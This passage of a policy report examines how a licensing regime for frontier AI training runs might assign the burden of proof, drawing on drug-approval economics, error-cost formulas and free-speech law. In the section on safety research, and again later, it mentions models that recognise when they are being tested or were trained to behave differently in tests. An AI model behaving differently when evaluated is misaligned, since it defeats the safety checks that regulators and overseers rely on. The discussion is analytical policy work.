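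REACH reduces this problem by requiring the benefits to outweigh the risk, but comparing them requires a fairly accurate estimate of the risk. Suppose a run would save 5,000 lives and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the run appears justified. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, twice the number saved. Chemical regulators can often draw on decades of health data, but an AI office would have to rely on the same uncertain forecasts that had failed to prove the run safe.

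Requiring developers to prove both safety and necessity blocks safe runs with ordinary commercial aims. Whether that is a mistake depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to temporarily stop the frontier from advancing, even a safe run defeats that purpose, so it makes sense to require a special reason for it. If they only want to prevent dangerous runs, a necessity requirement adds nothing once the developer has proved safety.

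A better rule for a safety law would require some protections no matter how necessary the training run is, such as strong security for the weights and isolation during testing. A developer that met these requirements could lower the standard of proof for the remaining safety questions by showing necessity, for example from 75% to "more likely than not." The application above would pass under this rule, while an otherwise identical application for a shopping assistant would fail.

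Necessity would matter less under a presumption of approval. The developer would need to raise it only after the regulator had justified a denial, and the law would have to state whether a showing of necessity could still lead to approval.

### Three claims about public benefit

A developer that says it needs a training run to defend hospitals against AI-enabled attacks could support that claim with a trial. Independent specialists would use the best available models to protect a copy of a real hospital network and record which attacks got through. The developer would then have to show, perhaps by comparing its last two models, that more computation would help stop those attacks.

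The claim of necessity would fail if software maintainers already knew of more flaws than they could repair, because finding more would not make hospitals much safer. It would also fail if the attacks were expected next month, since the run would take more than a year. A plan to sell the model to the public would count against the developer too, because hospital defenders could use the model without a general release.

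An applicant claiming a medical benefit needs to name a disease and a particular obstacle, because "accelerating medicine" is too vague to test. A stronger application might show that existing models can't predict which of several promising drugs will damage the liver, and include an outside laboratory's confirmation that better predictions would change which drugs it developed. But if most of the delay came from clinical trials, a better model would save little time. The regulator should also ask whether a smaller model trained on chemical data could make the predictions. A competitor's existing model would also count as an alternative, because patients need the treatment regardless of whose model helped find it.

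Safety research is harder to judge because some problems may appear only in more capable models. Li and colleagues found that newer models were better at recognizing when they were being tested, so a researcher might need a stronger model to study how that ability develops. But the same reasoning could justify every later run, since each new model may have problems that its predecessor lacked.

The developer should submit a plan for particular experiments and explain why existing models can't support them. It should also have tried to create the behavior it wants to study deliberately in an existing model, as Hua and colleagues did when they trained one to behave differently in tests. If the experiments still need a larger model, the run should stop at the first checkpoint that shows the behavior. A large backlog of similar experiments on existing models or a refusal to let outside researchers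 take part would weaken the claim that the run is necessary.

The office could also limit the license to noncommercial research. If the developer then withdrew its application, officials would have reason to doubt that research was its main aim, although the developer might be unable to pay for the run without selling the model.

### The rival argument

A developer may also argue that a competitor is about to train a more powerful model and that only its own run can prevent a dangerous lead. The developer would need evidence that the competitor has enough chips, electricity and skilled staff, and that the competitor's lead would cause a specific harm. The developer would also need to show that its model would prevent that harm and that officials couldn't stop the competitor by other means. Intelligence agencies are better placed than the applicant to judge most of this, and they have less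 to gain from exaggerating the threat.

The argument is weakest when the competitor is subject to the same licensing law, because the regulator can refuse both runs. It would also fail if the competitor lacked the chips, or if the applicant's run was likely to speed up the competitor's work, for example through theft of the weights.

If officials accept the argument once, they will struggle to reject it later, because it depends on what somebody else is doing. Suppose two developers have each trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The first gets a license for twice that amount by pointing to the second. The second then has better evidence than the first had, because its competitor is licensed for a larger run than its own, and it asks for twice the size of that run. After six such licenses, the largest run is 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 64 times the starting point. Both developers may have described their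 competitor accurately each time, and neither has gained a lasting lead.

A foreign competitor beyond the law's reach poses a more serious problem, since refusing a license at home won't stop a run abroad. But the foreign run doesn't show which domestic developer should get a license. Ten companies could cite it, and if it justified a license for one, it would justify licenses for all ten.

The methyl bromide ban faced a milder version of this problem. Developing countries had until 2015 to stop ordinary use, ten years longer than developed ones, so American strawberry growers could complain that foreign competitors still had the chemical. The "market disruption" test gave such complaints some weight, yet American exemptions kept shrinking and ended after 2016. This is only limited reassurance for AI, because governments fear losing a military advantage far more than losing strawberry sales.

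Lawmakers could have the government decide, separately from individual applications and using its own intelligence, whether a foreign run created a danger that only a domestic run could reduce. If it found such a danger, the government could allow one run, no larger than the danger required, and let developers compete for the license on safety. An applicant could cite a rival's progress as evidence of necessity only if the government had made that finding.

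## How the presumption changes what developers apply for

Officials see only the evidence that developers choose to file, and developers file only if they think applying is worth the cost. The review policy affects that choice by changing the chance of approval and the amount of evidence a developer has to pay for. A developer interested only in profit applies when the chance of approval multiplied by the value of the license exceeds the cost of applying.

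Suppose an application costs $50 million, mostly for safety tests and inspections, and a presumption of denial leaves a 20% chance of approval. A developer would still apply for a run worth $10 billion to it, because a 20% chance of that is worth $2 billion, but not for a run worth $200 million, because the same chance is worth only $40 million. The presumption therefore discourages the less profitable runs first, whether or not they are dangerous.

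### Applicants who know their run is unsafe

If a run is profitable enough, a developer has reason to apply even when it knows the run is unsafe, because reviewers sometimes approve unsafe runs by mistake. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, calculates how rare those mistakes must be to deter such applicants. In his model, a regulator announces its test in advance. A company that already knows whether its product is good then decides whether to pay for a trial, and the regulator sees only the result.

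Let *c* be the cost of applying, *b* the value of approval to the company, and *a* the chance that the regulator approves a bad product. A company with a bad product expects to gain *ab* − *c* from applying, so it is deterred only if *a* is less than *c*/*b*. The table assumes that an application costs $50 million.

| Value of approval | Break-even chance of wrongful approval | Expected gain if the chance is 5% |
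|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | None |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | $450 million |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | $4.95 billion |

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) applies the same $50 million cost to drug approval. If the FDA requires two successful trials, an ineffective drug has a 0.0625% chance of passing, so a company that knows its drug doesn't work would expect to lose money by seeking approval, even if approval were worth $10 billion. At that value, the company would break even on average if the FDA required a single strict trial, which the drug would have a 0.5% chance of passing. If success in either of two trials were enough, the chance would be almost 5% and the company could expect to gain $444 million. That last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, although the agency did approve aducanumab after one successful trial and one failure.

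In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) calculates a much more lenient deterrent level, about 15%, for an average late-stage drug trial. Bates and colleagues get stricter figures because they consider unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. Frontier training runs are probably closer to their case, since a developer planning to spend over a billion dollars on computation must expect a large return.

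A licensing office could hardly tell whether it had met a limit of 0.5% on the share of unsafe runs it approves. To show with 95% confidence that it had, it would have to review about 600 unsafe runs without approving any. At twenty applications a year, that would take 30 years even if every run were unsafe.

Penalties can provide some of the deterrence instead. Suppose officials caught half of the refused applicants that had hidden a known danger and fined each one they caught $1 billion. For a run worth $10 billion, the break-even chance of wrongful approval would rise from 0.5% to about 5.2%. Bates and colleagues list lawsuits and reputational damage among the deterrents their calculation omits. A developer might also fear the consequences of its own unsafe model, which would make a wrongful approval less valuable to it.

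Neither fines nor a strict test will reliably deter a developer that is unsure about its run and hopes for a very large payoff. Tetenov gives the example of a company that thinks its product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be very good. A harmful product would earn it nothing, and a very good one would earn it ten times as much as a useless one. Even if the regulator sets its test to deter applications for useless products, this company expects to profit from applying, while the regulator expects a loss. AI developers may well be in this position, because few would call their next model unsafe but many expect enormous returns if it works.

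A very strict test also discourages developers from applying for safe runs. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count it as the regulator's error when a company never submits a good product, just as when the regulator rejects one. They are especially concerned about products with low sales relative to their costs, such as drugs for rare diseases. In their model, companies also choose the size of the trial, and a company that knows its product is worse than existing ones runs the smallest trial the rules allow. A law on training runs should therefore set a minimum amount of testing, whatever the standard of proof.

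Tetenov finds that a regulator who expects at least some good applications should use a somewhat looser test than *c*/*b*. The extra bad products that a slightly looser test attracts are only marginally bad, while every good product gets a better chance of approval. This reasoning fails if the extra unsafe runs could cause a catastrophe.

Granting licenses in stages is another way to deter bluffing. Bates and colleagues propose limiting how much a company can earn according to the strength of its evidence. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the idea to evidence that arrives over time. They measure evidence with a score that averages at most 1 for a bad product, no matter when the applicant chooses to stop. A bad product therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20 and a 1 in 200 chance of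 reaching 200.

If an application costs $50 million, a single license worth $10 billion should require a score of 200. The office could instead grant a first stage worth $500 million at a score of 20, and the remaining $9.5 billion at a score of 380. A developer with an unsafe run could then expect at most $25 million from each stage, or $50 million in total, which would only cover the cost of applying. A developer with a safe run could start sooner but would need stronger evidence to finish. But officials can calculate such a score only if they know what results an unsafe run would produce, which is difficult when models recognize that they are being tested.

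### Applicants who choose when to stop testing

Developers can often keep testing until they like the results. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model an applicant that pays for research and can stop at any time. The applicant and the regulator start with the same belief about the product and both see every result, so they always agree on how likely it is to be good. The applicant gains from approval whether or not the product is good. It applies once the shared belief reaches the regulator's standard, and gives up if the belief falls so low that more research isn't worth the money.

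Suppose a reviewer starts out 40% confident that a run is safe, testing costs nothing, and the developer never gives up. Every safe run eventually wins approval, but some unsafe runs do too, because the developer files as soon as the evidence looks good enough and skips further tests that might have weakened it.

| Confidence the reviewer requires | Share of all runs that win approval | Share of unsafe runs that win approval |
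|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 75% | 53% | 22% |
| 95% | 42% | 3.5% |
| 99.3% | 40% | 0.5% |

Under a "clear and convincing" standard of 75% confidence, an unsafe run worth $10 billion would have a 22% chance of approval. The developer could get that chance without falsifying or hiding anything, just by choosing when to stop gathering evidence. The chance would be worth $2.2 billion, and applying would cost $50 million. To deter the application, the reviewer would have to require about 99.3% confidence.

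Real tests cost money, so developers sometimes give up. If this developer stopped testing once the reviewer's confidence had fallen to 20%, about a third of safe runs would never reach the 75% standard. If it stopped at 30%, more than half would never reach it. Henry and Ottaviani show that a higher standard makes the applicant give up sooner, because approval requires more evidence and so costs more. A strict presumption of denial can therefore produce very thorough applications and still leave officials with less evidence overall, since developers abandon runs whose early test results are poor.

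A regulator that can always ask for more research makes this worse. It doesn't pay for the research, so it tends to demand more than it would have chosen in advance, and applicants who foresee this quit earlier. Henry and Ottaviani find that both the regulator and the applicant do better if the regulator commits beforehand to a somewhat lower standard. This is a good reason to publish a standard under any presumption. After the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic, by contrast, a developer could not know how much testing would be enough.

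In Henry and Ottaviani's model, everyone sees every result. They note that private results would lead to the same outcome if the applicant could disclose them in a verifiable form and the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. Otherwise, an applicant can submit its best results and withhold the rest. An unsafe AI model with a 5% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests has a 64% chance of passing at least one.

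Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, conclude that regulators should correct more for the number of tests when extra tests add less to an applicant's costs. Extra automated tests of AI models add almost nothing. If all of the cost is fixed, one suitable correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a 5% rate would fall to 0.25% for each test.

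Applicants seem to exploit such opportunities. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants playing researchers chose their samples strategically to win approval, much as the theory predicted. Those playing evaluators departed significantly from the theory. A licensing office could reduce the problem by requiring developers to register each safety test before running it and to report every result.

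Developers can similarly exploit repeated applications. A first application may cost $50 million, but refiling it with a few new results might cost only $1 million. For a run worth $10 billion, even a 0.01% chance of wrongful approval would justify refiling. The office could deter this by requiring substantial new evidence or charging a large fee for each refiling.

### Large and small applicants

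*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), by the political scientists Carpenter and Ting, models how a company's costs affect which mistakes the regulator makes. The company has a better estimate of its product's quality than the regulator does, either high or low. It can run up to two public tests. At each point it can submit the product, test again or withdraw, and both testing and submitting cost money. The regulator would want to approve a product with a high estimate after one successful test, but a product with a low estimate only after two.

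When a product has had only a single success, the regulator often can't tell which kind it is. If the regulator approved every such product, every company would submit early, so it approves only some. This can deter companies from submitting the worst products, but it can't screen out those just below the regulator's standard.

When development is short, Carpenter and Ting predict more wrongful approvals for companies that can test cheaply, which are usually large. If such a company has a weak product, it would rather test again than risk an early rejection, so the regulator trusts its early submissions more and approves more of them. When development is long, they predict more wrongful approvals for small companies, because a small company that has kept paying for expensive tests appears confident in its product and the regulator trusts it too readily. They predict the opposite pattern for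 wrongful rejections.

A higher submission cost also increases wrongful approvals in Carpenter and Ting's model, whereas it deters bad applicants in Tetenov's. The results differ because Tetenov's regulator commits to a test in advance, while Carpenter and Ting's decides after receiving the submission and treats a costly one as a sign of quality. An expensive application process therefore protects the public only if officials don't relax their review because of the expense.

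Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on drugs. They measured wrongful approvals by the serious warnings added to the labels of 196 drugs after approval, and by foreign withdrawals among 1,071 drugs. As predicted, among larger companies with long development times, the more experienced ones had fewer wrongful approvals on both measures. The results for short development times were mixed, and one of those samples contained only 18 drugs.

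They also studied a 1992 law that charged companies a fee for each application to fund the hiring of more reviewers. The fee was small compared with the value of a faster decision, so the law probably made applying cheaper overall. Shorter review times were associated with fewer wrongful approvals, but the association was statistically significant on only one of two measures. Other changes in the same years, such as better ways of detecting a drug's hazards, could explain it.

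The drug company in Carpenter and Ting's model earns more from a better product, so its interests partly match the regulator's. AI developers differ because a training run that is risky for the public could be just as profitable as a safe one, at least until something goes wrong.

A fixed application cost hurts small developers more. Fifty million dollars would add about 3.5% to the cost of a run with $1.4 billion of computation, but 50% to that of a $100 million run. Small companies are also less able to risk losing that money. Bates and colleagues point out that companies that dislike risk may not apply even when their product is good. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) includes companies' wealth and sensitivity to risk in its estimate of how often the FDA approves ineffective drugs.

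### What drug companies and exporters have done

Companies don't apply to market most of the drugs they test on people. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records on 16,723 such drugs, and companies had submitted only 2,789 of them, or 16.7%. The others were abandoned or in limbo. A regulator's approval rate can therefore leave out five-sixths of the candidates. The 16.7% figure doesn't show how many good drugs the FDA's standards deterred companies from submitting, because many of the others must have failed.

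Drug companies also change their applications before the FDA decides on them, often after consulting the agency. This probably improves the applications, but it hides part of the FDA's influence, because a company that redesigns its trial after a meeting isn't counted as a refusal.

For exports, the best evidence that companies respond to the review policy comes from officials' expectations. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected more applications when it relaxed its policies for drones and the H200. The official who in 2025 urged exporters of launch-vehicle parts to reapply after being rejected evidently thought some of them needed encouragement. Export Compliance Daily reports that companies commenting on related space rules wanted the Bureau to make sure startups knew about those rules. A small exporter may fail to apply because it hasn't heard the policy has changed.

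Officials who write export rules also seem to expect redesign. The H200 rule requires exporters to explain design changes, and officials aimed the presumption about chips from advanced factories partly at customers who design around the transistor limit. But applicants don't give up valuable sales easily, as the tens of billions of dollars in licenses to supply Huawei show.

No licensing rule for AI training runs exists, so nobody has observed how developers respond to one. The nearest example is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 after the order against Anthropic, but it involved a finished model and an informal request.

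### Predictions for training runs

The predictions in the table are therefore conjectures. They combine the economic models with what drug companies and exporters have done, and assume that the three policies differ only in their presumption.

| | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review | Presumption of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of applications | Fewest | Depends on how developers expect the current officials to decide | Most |
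| Evidence in each application | Extensive | Aimed at the published criteria, if any | Close to the required minimum |
| Candor about risk | Developers hide bad results | Developers stress whatever officials seem to favor | Developers avoid tests that might reveal danger |
| Requested scope | Smaller runs, or stages | Similar to what others have obtained | The largest run the developer might want |
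| Lobbying | For exemptions and a higher threshold | Over individual applications | Against new grounds for refusal |
| Relocation | Strongest motive | Stronger if decisions are unpredictable | Weakest motive |
| Advantage of large developers | They can afford the evidence | They have better access to officials | They can afford to contest a refusal |

The prediction about candor could easily be wrong. Under a presumption of denial, a developer with a bad result has a strong reason to hide it. But if officials treat a missing test as a bad result, developers with good results will disclose them, and officials can infer that the others have bad ones. *Certified Safe* recommends approval requirements partly because they promote transparency. Under a presumption of approval, a developer has less to fear from describing ordinary risks honestly. But it also has a good reason not to investigate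 serious ones, since anything it finds could help the regulator justify a refusal. Requiring developers to run tests and report all the results would reduce both problems.

The effect on scope is also uncertain. A smaller run is easier to defend, so a presumption of denial should encourage developers to ask for less. But if each application costs $50 million, a developer might prefer to apply once for 10²⁷ FLOP than three times for smaller runs. Or it might stay just below the licensing threshold and improve its algorithms. *Certified Safe* says the major obstacles to its scheme include the weakness of a computation threshold as a filter and the unapproved use of models inside companies.

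Large developers would probably gain an advantage over small ones that need a license, especially under a presumption of denial. If the licensing threshold is high enough, though, only the largest companies will need a license. A presumption of approval wouldn't necessarily help small developers, because an overworked licensing office with a short deadline might concentrate on applicants it doesn't know and let familiar companies through.

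Relocation depends on whether developers have somewhere to go. If a presumption of denial reduced the chance of approval for a run worth $10 billion from 80% to 20%, the developer's expected loss would be $6 billion, enough to justify a very expensive move. But a government that controls exports of advanced chips could refuse to license exports to a developer that had left to avoid its training rules.

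## Who should bear the burden of proof

AI safety groups and writers in the precautionary tradition mostly want a developer to prove that its training run is safe, while market-oriented writers mostly want the government to prove that the run is dangerous. Both sides accept that officials will make mistakes, but they disagree about which mistakes are worse, who has the evidence, and how far to trust officials.

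### The case for presuming denial

Some harm is irreversible. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature stated that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists wrote in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, rather than on the public. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes both documents in an article published by the Cato Institute.

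Mark and Scher (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. They observe that governments usually regulate after a disaster, as the United States did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because it leaves the rest of the world intact. Mark and Scher fear that the world could not recover from a disaster caused by an AI system that surpasses human intelligence.

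Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all," because every choice creates risks, including doing nothing. If a refused run would have found flaws in hospital software, the principle would forbid the refusal as well as the run. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, offers a narrower principle that avoids this problem. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the "option" of preventing it later, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later. A temporary refusal keeps that option open but delays the run's benefits, and officials can decide that the delay isn't worth it.

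The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a market-oriented research group, uses option value to reach the opposite conclusion. It wants governments to wait for better information before imposing regulatory costs they can't reverse. Both arguments depend on which mistake is easier to correct. A refused developer can apply again later, but nobody can recall stolen weights. The group's argument is stronger if refusals last for years, because engineers and investors may leave the field. Sunstein's argument is therefore strongest for short refusals that prevent theft or loss of control.

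Developers also know more than anyone else about their own runs, and *Certified Safe* presents approval rules as a way to close this gap. It describes an American company that sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

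That company could have found the poison with a simple test, but an AI developer can't test a model it hasn't trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the nature of dangerous AI properties "murky and contested" and think regulation should mainly produce evidence for now. If they are right, the information gap justifies making developers disclose what they know (a burden of production), but it doesn't show that developers should lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. The best reply is that losing balanced cases gives a developer a reason to pay for safety research, though only if it thinks the research could win approval.

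Supporters of a moratorium can also argue that easy exceptions would defeat the ban. An opponent could answer that legislators who write an exemption must want some applicants to succeed. The methyl bromide ban survived many exemptions, but farmers asked for less each year, whereas AI developers keep asking for larger runs, so frequent approvals would probably leave little of an AI moratorium. This argument supports a presumption of denial only if lawmakers want to stop the frontier from advancing. If they want to screen out dangerous runs, a high approval rate may just mean that most runs are safe.

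### The case for presuming approval

The policy analyst Adam Thierer, a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation," argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless critics make a compelling case that serious harm will result. He allows for precaution against grave and irreversible harms, so his disagreement with Sunstein is partly about how much evidence a regulator should need to conclude that such a harm is possible.

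One reason to put the burden on critics is that nobody can prove a new technology safe in advance, so a law that demands such proof before granting a license is effectively a ban. But regulators rarely demand perfect safety. The FAA requires manufacturers to show that a new type of aircraft is safe before they sell it, and *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to its publication in 2024, with over ten million flights a year. Manufacturers can fly a prototype without passengers, which gives them evidence that an AI developer lacks before training. A small first stage of training could provide similar evidence. The impossibility of proof is thus a good argument against a strict standard for a whole frontier run, but a weaker one against requiring the developer to justify a small first stage.

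Another argument is that officials are more likely to be blamed for a harmful approval than for a harmful delay. People injured by an approved drug know whom to accuse, but patients whom a delayed drug would have saved may never learn of it. Daniel Carpenter, whose work with Ting appears above, describes in *Reputation and Power* (2010) how much the FDA's authority depends on its reputation for protecting the public. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. An official who approved a good drug six months early would be unlikely to receive similar recognition. If officials already lean toward refusal, a presumption of denial strengthens that tendency.

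Carpenter has also argued that a trusted regulator can enlarge a market, because buyers have more confidence in approved products. Officials may also face pressure to approve, as when Kessler reportedly pushed them to speed up approvals of H200 exports. A licensing office with five or ten wealthy applicants could well become too friendly to them. Lawmakers would need to know whether the pressure to approve or the pressure to deny was stronger before they used a presumption to correct for it.

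Delay also harms people, and some of it comes from rules written without AI in mind. The International Center for Law & Economics points to FAA and vehicle safety rules that assume a human operator and so prevent the approval of autonomous systems. It adds that the FDA's approval process for medical devices suits products that stay the same and poorly suits AI that keeps changing. A rule on training runs could become just as outdated. How many people a delay would hurt depends on whether the model would have helped them soon and whether an existing model could do the same work.

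The case for refusing a training run is weaker when a foreign government would allow a similar one, because a rival could go ahead anyway. Mark and Scher reply that an approval system could strengthen the United States against its rivals by keeping valuable technology out of their hands. This is plausible when rivals would otherwise steal the technology, since officials could require better security, but it doesn't apply to a rival with enough chips and talent to train its own model.

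Critics of discretion worry more about abuse than about the average decision. Londoño expects an agency with power over AI models to punish companies that are out of political favor, and he considers the danger greater because AI produces expressive content. But he wants Congress to replace the current informal reviews with a statutory system that has clear criteria and applies only to significant risks. Clear criteria would limit favoritism under either presumption. For example, the FCC's cable rule presumes that some applicants are unqualified but states what they have to show.

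Even with clear criteria, a presumption of approval offers companies some extra protection. An official who wants to punish a company must find evidence against it, whereas under a presumption of denial the official need only remain unconvinced. Neither presumption prevents an official from helping a favored company by accepting weak evidence of safety or failing to look for evidence of danger.

### The error-cost rule

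A simple calculation can test the claim that delay costs less than disaster. Let *p* be the probability that the run causes a catastrophe, *B* the net benefit to society if it doesn't, and *L* the loss if it does. Approval has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, and a permanent refusal has a value of zero. Officials should therefore approve the run if

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If a safe run would be worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a run should go ahead only if its chance of catastrophe is below 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. That would allow a run with a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe but not one with a 1 in 500 chance.

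This version assumes that society loses the whole benefit when officials refuse. Suppose instead that the developer can train the model a year later and that the delay costs 10% of the benefit, or $1 billion. The threshold then depends on what happens during the year.

| Effect of refusing the run | Approve now if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| Society loses the benefit permanently | 0.1% |
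| After a year, a reliable test shows whether the run is safe | 0.01% |
| After a year, better methods have halved the risk | 0.02% |
| After a year, nothing has changed | 0.1% |

With a reliable test, a refusal costs only the delay, so the $10 billion in the formula becomes $1 billion and the threshold falls by a factor of ten. This calculation illustrates Sunstein's option. If officials learn nothing and the methods don't improve, the delay wastes $1 billion on a safe run and only postpones a dangerous one. A presumption of denial is therefore much easier to defend if somebody is using the time to develop better tests or safeguards. Repeated refusals also weaken the case for denial, because if each year costs a tenth of the remaining benefit, more than half of the original benefit is gone after seven years.

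A foreign rival also changes the calculation. If there is a 50% chance that the rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, refusing the domestic run prevents only half of the expected loss, so the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. At a 90% chance, the threshold is about 1%. These figures assume that the rival's run brings the home country no benefit. If it does, the domestic run adds less benefit and the threshold is lower. The presence of a rival can therefore justify accepting more risk, but the size of the risk still matters.

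The rule also shows why developers shouldn't make the decision themselves. Suppose the developer would receive the whole $10 billion benefit and is worth $500 billion, which is the most its shareholders can lose. Its threshold is then about 2%, twenty times society's. Even a perfectly honest and well-informed developer would have this higher threshold.

### When a presumption adds anything

A presumption matters because someone has to produce an estimate of a run's risk, and because the evidence may be too weak to show whether that risk exceeds the threshold. If officials already had a reliable estimate, they could compare it with the threshold and wouldn't need a presumption.

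Lawmakers can then choose the presumption that does less damage across all the doubtful applications. In the example near the beginning, two of the ten doubtful runs are dangerous. If each dangerous run has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, approving all ten has an expected loss of $200 billion and a benefit of about $100 billion, so the office should presume denial. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $20 billion, so the office should presume approval. The expected loss equals the benefit when the chance is about 0.5%.

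The ordinary standards of proof don't fit stakes this unequal. If the developer must prove that the run won't cause a catastrophe, a "more likely than not" standard makes sense only when the loss from a catastrophe equals the benefit of the run. "Clear and convincing" evidence, at 75% confidence, makes sense when the loss is three times the benefit. If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, the reviewer would have to be about 99.9% confident.

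The law should tell reviewers to consider how large the risk could be if the developer is wrong, as well as how likely the developer is to be right. If the developer only had to prove with clear and convincing evidence that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%, it could meet this test with a run that the error-cost rule would reject. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the chance is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 20% probability that it is 1%. The average is about 0.2%, twice the limit.

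The calculation has more serious problems when the possible losses are extreme. Economists have no agreed way to put a price on human extinction. If the loss were a quadrillion dollars, the threshold would be 0.001%, and an infinite loss would rule out every run with any risk. Refusing a run might also carry a tiny chance of extinction, for example if the model would have helped stop a pandemic. With infinite losses on both sides, the result is undefined, which is a mathematical version of Sunstein's objection.

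Also, probably no one can tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.2% risk, because the available tests can show so little about a model that doesn't exist yet. The formula is more useful for finding out which assumptions a decision depends on than for deciding a close case. It also treats each run separately. If officials approved twenty runs a year, each with a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2% a year and 18% over ten years. Each approval could be reasonable by itself even if the total risk was more than the public would accept. An annual cap on total risk would address this, but officials would have to decide which runs to allow under it.

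Finally, the formula assumes a fixed set of applications, but the presumption affects which unsafe runs developers apply for. Lawmakers should therefore estimate what share of applications would be for dangerous runs under the policy they are considering, not the current one.

### Free speech and the government's burden

The U.S. Constitution might settle part of the question. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a law that required cinema owners to get a license for each film, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected, and that the process had to lead to a prompt court decision. If a training run counts as speech as a film does, Congress can't simply require the developer to prove that the run is safe. Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government would have to persuade a judge, is closer to the procedure *Freedman*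 requires than an ordinary license is.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein raised this objection to an export license requirement. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, which the government treated as a munition that needed a license. He sued, and a federal district court agreed that the requirement restrained his speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Neither ruling is binding precedent today, and other courts have protected the expressive side of software while allowing the government to regulate what it does.

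Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms, while the weights are numbers that instruct a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may express something although its elevator shafts and foundations do not. On this view, a training run is conduct, and an official who refuses to license one because the data center is insecure is not judging anyone's message.

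Opponents can reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts are hard to separate. The Supreme Court has also protected the means of speech, striking down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. And it has recognized a right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda, and that right might extend to people who want to read a model's answers. But the Minnesota tax singled out the press, whereas a limit on computation would apply equally to a model for designing proteins. Users could also keep using every existing model.

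The conduct argument is therefore fairly strong when officials refuse a run because of its size or security, but weaker when they refuse because of what the model might say. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a chapter on manipulation, and an office that refused a run because the model might be too persuasive about politics would look much more like a film censor. Congress could reduce this risk by putting the burden of proof on the government whenever an objection depends on the content of the model's expected output.

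If the courts treat training licenses as content-neutral, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) is a more helpful precedent for the government. The Supreme Court allowed Chicago to require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permit rules had nothing to do with what people said. But it required adequate standards and effective review by a court. A law that copied export control's one-sentence presumptions and its exemption from most judicial review might fail even this milder test.

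Mark and Scher expect approval rules to survive a free-speech challenge and think slow agency rulemaking is a bigger obstacle. They are less confident that classifying AI research would survive such a challenge. A ban on publishing the research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A training license that required developers to keep their methods secret could face the same challenge, even if the limit on training itself was valid.

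They also advise Congress to define what entitlement a developer has to build a model, and when it begins. The presumption affects this, because a law that requires officials to grant a license unless they justify a refusal gives the developer a stronger claim to a fair hearing than one that leaves the decision to their discretion.

### A split by quantity: the AI Diffusion Rule

Lawmakers don't have to choose one presumption for every application. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined several, depending on where advanced chips were going and how many had gone there already. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security gives these review policies:

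| Destination or buyer's headquarters | Review policy for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Eighteen close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries, within the country's quota | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries, above the quota | Policy of denial |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | Presumption of denial |

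Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts this at about 50,000 H100 chips. The United States could double a country's quota in return for assurances from that country's government.

The Bureau wanted to let these countries develop any model short of the frontier. It also expected a gradual spread of chips and weights to give it time to understand the risks of each generation of models, which is another form of the option argument. But the quota was generous by the standards of early 2025. A company with all 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months with the chips running at 40% of full speed.

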